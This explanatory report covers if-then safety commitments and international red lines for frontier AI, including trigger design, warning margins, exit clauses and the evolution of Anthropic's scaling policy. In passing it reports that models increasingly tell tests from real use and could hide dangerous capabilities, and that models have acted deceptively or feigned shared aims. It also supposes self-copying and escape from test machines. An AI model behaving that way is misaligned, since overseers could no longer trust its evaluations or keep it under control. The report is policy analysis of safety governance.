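# Conditional commitments and international red lines for AI: how they work and where they have been tried

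## What are conditional commitments and red lines?

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated safety measure if a stated condition is met. For instance, an AI developer might promise that if one of its models can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it without safeguards that stop users from getting that help. A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit, such as a rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

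AI developers first adopted conditional commitments in late 2023. Many people in the field call them if-then commitments, the name Holden Karnofsky used in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Red lines have a longer history outside AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints.

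### Models, safeguards and tests

Both instruments mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, debugging a program and answering questions about virology. Developers train a model by having computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

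After training a model, a developer can use it internally before releasing it. It may then offer the model through an online service that it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It matters which of these stages a promise covers, because a developer that promises only to withhold release may still train the model and use it internally. A thief who copies the weights escapes every control on the public service, and a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them.

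Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or loss of control of a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who their customers are and secure the model's weights. None of these measures is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

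Developers and outside testers find out whether a model needs such measures by running capability evaluations, which test whether it can do a specified dangerous or important task. Nobody can test directly whether a novice with a chatbot could build and release a biological weapon, since a successful experiment would be an attack. Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment primer that in 2024 most testers used much easier tests, such as questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those is unlikely to replace an expert adviser on weapons, but a good score is less conclusive.

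### A condition and a ban

The condition in a conditional commitment is its trigger. For AI, the trigger is usually a capability threshold, meaning something the model is able to do. Developers publish their thresholds, and the safeguards that go with each, in policies called safety frameworks.

Under the promise about biological weapons, a developer only has to test a model that falls below the threshold. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must put the safeguards in place and hold the model back until they are ready. A developer can therefore keep the promise and still sell access to a model that contains the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, provided the safeguards keep that knowledge from customers.

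Unlike a conditional commitment, a red line applies whatever safeguards are in place. For example, no safeguards would make it permissible to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Jackson and colleagues find the same premise in the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, whose drafters held that some risks call for prohibition rather than careful management. Once states have agreed on a red line, they do not weigh the costs and benefits again for each new system.

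The two instruments also require different evidence. The biological promise depends on what a model can do, and establishing that requires a capability evaluation. The nuclear rule is about who or what gives the order, so a state could break it with a primitive program as easily as with a frontier model.

Conditional commitments and red lines both depend on a judgement about how much risk is too much, which no test can supply. The announcement for *Extreme risks from AI*, an Inter-Parliamentary Union webinar for legislators, treats this as a question about what a society is willing to accept, and therefore one for elected representatives. When the commitment is a company's own policy, the company makes that judgement.

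People sometimes call a conditional commitment a red line. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite an OpenAI rule as an example of red lines already in use inside companies. The rule covers models above a critical level of capability in cyberattack, and it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI may resume once it has specified those safeguards, so the rule is a conditional commitment with a severe response, not a permanent ban.

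The two instruments are easy to confuse because they combine easily. Many safety frameworks arrange several thresholds in ascending order. Meta's, in the version that Bengio and colleagues summarise, has three levels of risk. At "moderate" the company releases the model with appropriate safeguards, at "high" it does not release the model, and at "critical" it stops development. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes a similar arrangement with a "yellow line" before the red line. Below the yellow line a model needs only basic testing, but once the model crosses it, the developer must meet more rigorous safety requirements because the model may be approaching the red line.

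Suppose states wanted to ban AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without human permission, as several lists of proposed red lines would. They could require more frequent testing once a model could do single steps of the process, such as renting a server, and strict isolation once it could do most of them. These earlier thresholds would give developers warning and time to prepare. The ban would come last, and states would agree in advance that no further safeguard could lift it. If the last rule were instead "stop until the safeguards improve", the whole series would consist of conditional commitments.

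### The timing problem

Most safety rules follow accidents. After a plane crash, engineers study the cause and regulators change the rules to make later aircraft safer. This works poorly for some AI harms, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon or the loss of control over an autonomous system. These could be irreversible or very large, which leaves little room to learn by trial and error, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. Penalties have the same weakness because they also come after the harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), accept fines and liability as deterrents but doubt that they are enough when the stakes are high.

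Yet a rule written well ahead of the danger rests on guesses about when a capability will arrive and what form it will take, and a legislature that guesses wrong may entrench a useless rule. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities change faster than evidence about their effects arrives, so policymakers risk a bad rule if they act early and serious harm if they wait for proof.

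The biological example shows how narrow the gap can be. In the 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky judged that even the best models of the day probably could not add much to the number of people able to carry out a catastrophic attack. During 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those results fell well short of proof that the models would help, so a government that insisted on proof would have had no grounds for requiring the safeguards. A government that had imposed them on every model in 2024 would have burdened systems that, in Karnofsky's judgment, did not need them.

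A conditional commitment deals with this by having the developer decide now, while there is time to think, what it will do. Test results then determine when it must act. A red line, by contrast, takes effect at once, while it is easy to obey. For example, a state that has never handed launch decisions to a machine gives up little by ruling it out.

Neither device fully removes the difficulty. If adequate safeguards take a year to build, a test that detects the capability only on the day it arrives comes a year too late, unless the developer pauses until they are ready. Developers can therefore set the trigger below the dangerous level, so that they must respond when a model comes near the capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends such margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues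 report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

A conditional commitment also covers only the dangers written into it. In April 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.5 "High", a level it had defined beforehand, and introduced safeguards and a programme of restricted access for trusted users. The model had completed a long cyberattack exercise in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced the same month, completed it in 6 of 10. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) records that this triggered nothing in Anthropic's framework, because the framework had no threshold for cyberattack. Anthropic could still choose to take precautions, but it had not promised any for that case.

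### From company policy to treaty

The same commitment can be more or less binding depending on where it appears. Company policy is among the least binding forms, because a developer writes its own safety framework, decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and can rewrite the text. The framework may also include an exit clause, which lets the developer suspend, weaken or leave the commitment in stated circumstances, such as when a rival that has made no such promise is about to overtake it. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standard audits.

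Developers can also make a pledge jointly, committing to the same text in front of an audience. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. There is no penalty for breaking the pledge. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published the frameworks they had promised.

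A political declaration is a commitment by governments, and it also has no legal force. At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement on identifying thresholds that frontier AI should not cross without effective mitigation. In 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. A government that broke such a commitment would damage its reputation and lose trust, but no court could make it comply.

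A statute can make commitments binding within one jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to be open about their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents. A company can't drop a legal duty by editing its website, though it may still escape the duty by working from a country without such a law.

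Treaties exist partly to close that gap. A treaty binds the states that join it, as the Biological Weapons Convention has done since 1975, and each state must then pass laws that apply to the companies on its territory. A treaty may also provide for verification, which is how others check that a party is keeping its commitment. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer from September 2025, sorts the existing limits on AI into legal bans, non-binding "soft law" and voluntary commitments. It finds that these limits are fragmented, mostly national or regional, and often lacking clear definitions and enforcement.

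However, a commitment's legal force is separate from its strictness, so comparing commitments means considering both. A company may promise in its own policy to stop development, while an enforceable law may require only that the company publish that policy.

### Why not simply stop?

An immediate halt would need no thresholds. It could be a pause, in which one developer temporarily stops training, internal use or release, or a moratorium, which several parties observe together.

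Supporters of conditional commitments and red lines answer that people who disagree about when the danger will come can still agree on what to do if it does. Karnofsky makes this point in the Carnegie Endowment primer. A halt today, supporters say, requires people to agree that the danger is close. They add that both instruments leave harmless systems alone, so the public keeps the benefits of AI in the meantime.

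Critics reply that no test can fully rule out a dangerous capability, so a developer may continue in good faith after the condition has been met. They also argue that a company with a large potential market has a strong incentive to conclude that the time to act is still some way off, so a promise to stop later in effect permits it to keep going.

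## How is a conditional safety commitment designed?

The force of a conditional commitment depends largely on the wording of its five parts: the trigger, the test, the response, whoever decides whether a model has met the trigger, and the exit clause. One weak part can make the whole commitment ineffective. For example, a strict duty to withhold a dangerous model won't prevent its release if the developer tests so rarely that it discovers the danger afterward.

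### Karnofsky's scheme

Holden Karnofsky worked on conditional safety commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and set them out as a general scheme in two papers in 2024. In the first, a Carnegie Endowment primer published that September, he calls the trigger a "tripwire capability". A developer may deploy a model with such a capability only if a determined user would reliably fail to get dangerous help from it, and may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

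To comply with the rule on storage, a developer has to stop training before the model reaches the tripwire, because once it has trained a dangerous model, it is already storing one. Karnofsky accepts that this probably means pausing at the first warning signs.

The second paper is about which capabilities deserve this treatment. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria:

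- There is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm beyond the risks society already faces.
- The safeguards could be difficult to build. If they are quick and cheap, developers should adopt them now and skip the commitment.
- Without safeguards, there is a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
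- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

He offers six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattack, and the others concern persuasion and the automation of AI research. With the example figures from his September primer filled in, the first candidate comes to this:

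A model crosses the tripwire if it can advise a would-be attacker interactively and as effectively as a human expert, giving the attacker a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could plausibly cause catastrophic damage. The attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise or experience in the field.

A model that only provides textbook facts does not meet the condition, because the attacker must have a real chance of succeeding. Helping trained weapons scientists falls under a separate candidate, which covers state programmes.

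Karnofsky calls the list a sketch, and none of its six tripwires had a detailed public risk analysis behind it. He thought the case for the two cyberattack tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered new safeguards for cyberattacks in April 2026. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

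### The trigger

Most safety frameworks use capability triggers. METR found them in 9 of the 12 policies it examined, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Their main advantage is that a developer can test for a capability before anyone outside the company uses the model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends relying mainly on capability triggers. Its example is a model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts at writing code that spreads through a computer network and does damage, such as wiping a server. Evaluators can count those successes. However, a capability trigger does not depend on who can use the model, and the same skill is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one with a hundred vetted users.

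A trigger based on estimated risk can allow for that difference. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes measuring risk as expected harm. For each type of attack, the developer multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and by the harm from each success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected harm rises to $40 million, so the model has added $30 million.

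The method then adjusts this figure for how the developer releases the model. A public online service counts as 1 and restricted access as less than 1. Published weights can count as more than 1, because users can remove the safeguards.

The hard part is finding the numbers. The paper puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, but the estimate behind that figure has a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper found too little evidence to propose a limit for biological weapons. A developer that wanted to avoid acting could choose low estimates and defend each one.

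The paper proposes using the risk estimate to set the capability threshold, and then testing for the capability. This seems better because people can argue about the estimate's inputs before a particular product is waiting for release. The two kinds of trigger give different results in practice. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattack refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

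An incident can also be a trigger. A developer might promise to stop using a model if someone steals its weights, or if the model breaks out of the computers used to test it. Nobody can then dismiss the danger as hypothetical. The drawback is that something has already gone wrong, so incident triggers suit harms that start small, such as fraud. Karnofsky points out that early cases of fraud might lead banks to improve their detection before the losses became very large. With an engineered pandemic, there might be no small early cases to learn from.

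Training compute is the simplest trigger to apply because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But it is a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that intolerable risks do not necessarily require large training runs. Crossing a compute threshold is therefore a better reason to run a test than to halt a project.

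Automated AI research needs a different kind of trigger because it could worsen many risks without leading to one particular kind of attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes tracking the overall rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the earlier trend. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research includes a similar condition, a dramatic acceleration compared with 2022–2024. A weakness of both triggers is that they detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

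### The test and its timing

A trigger is of little use without a test and a threshold score. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* found that only xAI's framework named the tests the company would use, and even xAI had not decided which scores would require a response. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* advises experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute over the final result does far more damage than one during design. Once the result is in, a launch date may depend on it.

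Limit evals are for models that pass easier tests, such as biology questions. For the weapons tripwire, the model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that succeeded might still be unable to help a real attacker, but no practical test could then establish that. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. Without such a rule, a commitment leaves the developer free to treat every unclear result as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

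The commitment also has to say how often the developer will test. Nine of the 12 policies in METR's count did so. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. OpenAI's required one at every twofold increase. With a schedule like this, tests become more frequent when training speeds up. But a model can gain abilities after training, for instance when someone gives it better tools, so the developer also needs to test at fixed time intervals.

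### The response

The response can restrict training, internal use or release, and the right choice depends on where the harm would come from. Withholding release is enough if the danger is what customers might do with the model. Limits on storage and internal use are needed if the model could be stolen or could dangerously speed up AI research inside the company. Halting training is the most burdensome response, but it is the only one that prevents the dangerous model from existing.

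METR found conditions for halting deployment in 9 of the 12 policies and for halting development in 8. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises a rule that stops development only after a model has passed the critical threshold, because by then a model with critical capabilities and inadequate safeguards would already exist. The rule also doesn't require proof that the safeguards work before development resumes. A stronger rule would make the company pause before the threshold and test the safeguards before resuming. Karnofsky describes one such test, in which a separate team tries to get dangerous help from the model and approves the safeguards only if the team fails.

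A commitment can begin with steps milder than a halt. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which concerns a possible government-led effort to build very powerful AI, recommends a significant gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that trigger a pause. Overseers would then hear about a problem while they still had time to examine it.

The response must also be achievable. A demanding promise can help a company prepare. Anthropic said its 2023 policy had forced its security and other safety teams to hire much faster. But if nobody knows how to build the required safeguard, the promise amounts to an indefinite halt, which gives the developer a strong reason to conclude that its model has not met the trigger.

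### How early must the warning come?

The trigger must be set far enough below the dangerous level to allow for how much a model can improve between tests and while staff prepare the safeguards.

Suppose the developer tests every six months, the safeguards take three months to prepare, and capability doubles every four months. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level just after a test. The developer finds out six months later and needs another three months to prepare the safeguards. In those nine months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. For the safeguards to be ready in time, the warning level must be no higher than about 21 percent (1/4.8) of the dangerous level.

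The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR usually measures capability by the length of task a model can complete with 50 percent success, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025, but only 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a version of the measure that requires 80 percent success.

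| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Warning level, as a share of the dangerous level | Warning level if the developer pauses as soon as it detects the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.4 times | 12% | 24% |
| 4 months | 4.8 times | 21% | 35% |
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 41% | 55% |

The last column shows the effect of a pause. If training stops on the day of the alarm, capability can grow only during the six months between tests, so the warning level can be set higher. More frequent testing also allows a higher level. With a four-month doubling time and monthly tests, it rises to 50 percent even without a pause.

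The calculation assumes steady exponential growth, accurate tests and a scale on which "half as capable" means something. None of these assumptions is secure. A sudden jump in ability would make even the calculated margins too small. If danger began at tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the four-month case would put the warning level at about 8 hours. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it could measure the warning level but not the dangerous level. There is no agreed scale for capabilities related to biological weapons.

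The figures are still useful for checking actual proposals. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests setting a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. On the assumptions above, a threshold at half the dangerous level leaves time for one doubling, which takes seven months at the older rate and four at the faster one. The developer in the example needs nine months, so either rate leaves too little time.

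Anthropic's 2023 policy applied the same reasoning to compute. It required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and set a larger, sixfold safety buffer so that training could continue safely during the evaluations. The buffer accounts for growth between tests, but it may not leave enough time to build safeguards, which takes months however much compute the developer is using.

### False alarms and missed alarms

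A lower warning level catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones. How low to set it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If going ahead has probability *p* of causing a certain harm of size *H*, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. A pause that would prevent the harm is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, the loss the pause would cause. Karnofsky uses the same comparison to select tripwires: the reduction in expected damage from the safeguards should outweigh their downsides, including any delay to useful applications.

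If a pause costs $2 billion and the harm would be $100 billion, the pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 2 percent. A developer would therefore be right to pause in many cases where the model is probably harmless. Drawing up safeguards in advance for $50 million is worthwhile at any probability above 0.05 percent, provided that the safeguards would prevent the harm. Because cheaper responses make sense at lower probabilities, it is reasonable to attach inexpensive duties to early triggers and keep the pause for later ones.

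Now suppose that 5 of every 100 new models would each cause the $100 billion harm. A strict trigger stops 3 of those 5, along with 2 harmless models. The five pauses cost $10 billion and the two missed models cause $200 billion of harm, for a total of $210 billion. A looser trigger stops all 5 dangerous models but also 35 harmless ones, and its 40 pauses cost $80 billion. The looser trigger is much better, even though seven out of eight of its alarms are false. If the harm were below $35 billion per model, the strict trigger would be better.

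Nobody knows these numbers, and a pause may only reduce or postpone the harm. The formula also leaves out the effect of false alarms on a developer's credibility. If a developer halts repeatedly over harmless models, its staff, its rivals and governments may stop taking its warnings seriously. This matters most in cases like the biological tests of 2025, which did not establish whether the new models were dangerous.

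A company also bears most of the losses from its own pause, because it gives up sales and falls behind competitors, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside it. So a company and a government could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to stop.

### Who decides?

The simplest arrangement is for the developer's own executives to decide whether a model has met the trigger. They know the model best, can act quickly, and need not show sensitive results to outsiders, but they also have the most to lose if they decide that it has. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis of the company's safety framework, that Anthropic gave this conflict of interest as a reason for rewriting its policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare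 that its models had reached it.

One remedy is to involve people with less at stake. A developer can require its board to approve the decision, let staff report violations anonymously, or pay an outside auditor to check the results. A regulator could go further and make the finding in the developer's place. All of this requires that outsiders be able to repeat the measurement, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that companies often rely on their own private tests. It proposes a shared measurement procedure and a common minimum threshold, with each company free to be stricter.

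The other remedy is to reduce the consequences for a company of admitting that a model is dangerous. If the company then has to publish a report rather than halt, it has less reason to hide the danger. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2026. The drawback is that the response is weaker, and the company still writes the report itself. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's policy requires independent review of these reports only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic defends this by saying that no well-established organisations exist to review them more widely. Williams and Freund answer that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

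Outside judgement seems the better remedy where the stakes are highest, because it leaves the promised response intact. Karnofsky also expected the approach's success to depend on qualified auditors and eventually on regulation. He did not expect voluntary promises alone to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### The exit clause

An exit clause mainly guards against handing the lead to a less careful rival. Karnofsky's sample wording lets a company stop complying if someone outside the commitment "is close to building more capable models than ours". In a close race, some rival is nearly always about to take the lead, so this clause is easy to invoke.

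METR drafted a more demanding version. A developer may continue only if it has strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models and has exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It must then work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself, and tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe. Using this clause would seriously damage a company's public standing, which gives it a reason not to do so lightly.

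Small changes in wording can make an exit clause apply in many more situations. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's original clause applied in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy required only that a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That could happen in ordinary competition, even if no extreme emergency ever arose.

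A company can also build the condition about rivals into the promise itself. With an exit clause, it starts with strict safeguards and may relax them if others do not match them. It could instead start with modest safeguards and promise to strengthen them if others do the same or if it gains a clear lead. If every developer cooperates, both designs result in the same safeguards. If none do, only the company with an exit clause must publicly justify going ahead without strict safeguards.

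Williams and Freund would still rather a company be open about its limits than maintain a promise to pause that it would not honour. That is reasonable as a view of one company's honesty. But they acknowledge that dropping the promise loses two benefits: a promise to pause makes it more embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would be a credible signal of danger.

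### The retroactive argument

Some critics think the history of AI already shows what is wrong with conditional commitments. They say a careful person writing triggers in 2020 might plausibly have required developers to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. According to the critics, models have since done such things or come close, and no pause followed. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which developers would act as if they had made the promise in 2020. Developers would pause until safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards and those safeguards were fully in place. The critics would want a pause even if the evidence that a model had crossed the line were ambiguous, because they think it is enough that a system looks potentially dangerous.

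A trigger is supposed to indicate that serious harm is near, and many triggers written in 2020 would probably have failed to do that. Someone writing then might have assumed that only a very powerful system would deceive its developers, but models too weak to do much damage by deception can also deceive them. Under Karnofsky's criteria, deception would not qualify as a tripwire without an account of how it leads to a catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that developers can set thresholds for current and near-future models but cannot easily foresee which safeguards much more capable ones will need. It expects both thresholds and safeguards to change as developers regularly reassess them.

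Karnofsky goes further in another December 2024 article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He defends publishing rough commitments early and revising them often, as software companies do with products. He argues that mature risk management could take decades and that the realistic alternative to a rough commitment is usually none at all. On this view, replacing a poor trigger is a sign that the method is working.

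A developer could use the reply to explain away every threshold it crosses. A company that has learned that a trigger was badly chosen will publish much the same revision as one that finds the trigger inconvenient. Timing helps to tell them apart. A change deserves more trust if the company makes it before seeing the test results, and gives its reasons and a replacement trigger, than if the company makes it with a finished model waiting for release.

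The retroactive argument gives critics grounds to ask any developer that dismisses an old trigger which result, on which test, would make it stop now. It does not show that developers owe anyone a pause, because they never made the promise. It is also easy in hindsight to pick out the triggers that models have passed and forget the ones they have not.

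## What have AI developers promised, and how have the promises changed?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic at first promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

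### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

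Anthropic's central promise applied if it became able to train models faster than it could make them safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026): "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Scaling means training larger and more capable models. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that it would always know its next stopping point.

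The same document allowed Anthropic to amend the policy if the board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic said it expected most amendments to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. The document's only provision about rivals was the narrow clause for an "extreme emergency".

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

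In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but it gave itself more flexibility in how to keep that promise. Some of the changes loosened requirements that the company had just missed. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval between evaluations to six months. The company also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold safety buffer required by the 2023 policy, and the new version dropped that figure.

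Anthropic explained both changes, saying that the short interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. Both reasons are plausible, but in each case the company relaxed a rule after failing to meet it.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records two other changes from October 2024. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research. It also replaced its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) with a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on safeguards, but stricter safeguards would no longer be required automatically.

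Version 2.0 also contained the broader exit clause, which covered any competitor that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. To use the clause, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons. It also withdrew its promise to define each level's tests in advance, saying capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. Two months later it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, while ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

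Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the company had to stop, and the change extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from stolen weights. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

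### What replaced the promise

Anthropic dropped that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and divided its measures into two lists. The first contains what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic believes these would keep catastrophic risk low if every frontier developer followed them, but it does not promise to follow them alone.

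The lists can differ widely, as they do for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold, revised in May 2026, is a model that can replace the rare experts a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that would hold against even well-resourced attackers. That would probably require roughly Security Level 4, the second highest of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. Anthropic had committed to this level of security under its old policy. However, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

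The most demanding threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 each year from more compute and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, or 9 in all. At double the rate, a year's gain would be a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

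Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, clarifies that Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, the tools might double the pace of research that would otherwise have fallen to half its old rate, leaving overall progress no faster than before. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

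Two new kinds of document accompany the lists. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out non-binding goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and the company grades its own progress. For instance, it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April.

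Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, assessing the danger from its released models and from some it uses only internally. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust asks for one, though that review may be private. Otherwise, an outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need.

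METR, an outside evaluator, has already examined part of the August 2026 report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but thinks that Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Outsiders can use a public disagreement like this to press the company, but it does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

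### When would Anthropic still delay?

An appendix to the policy describes two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic believes it has lost its significant lead.

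In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A third provision applies when a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at comparable cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.

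These provisions don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor careful rivals, so it has promised no delay. It may also be unable to tell which case it is in, because companies keep their most advanced models and many of their safeguards secret. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to decide. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not promise to do so.

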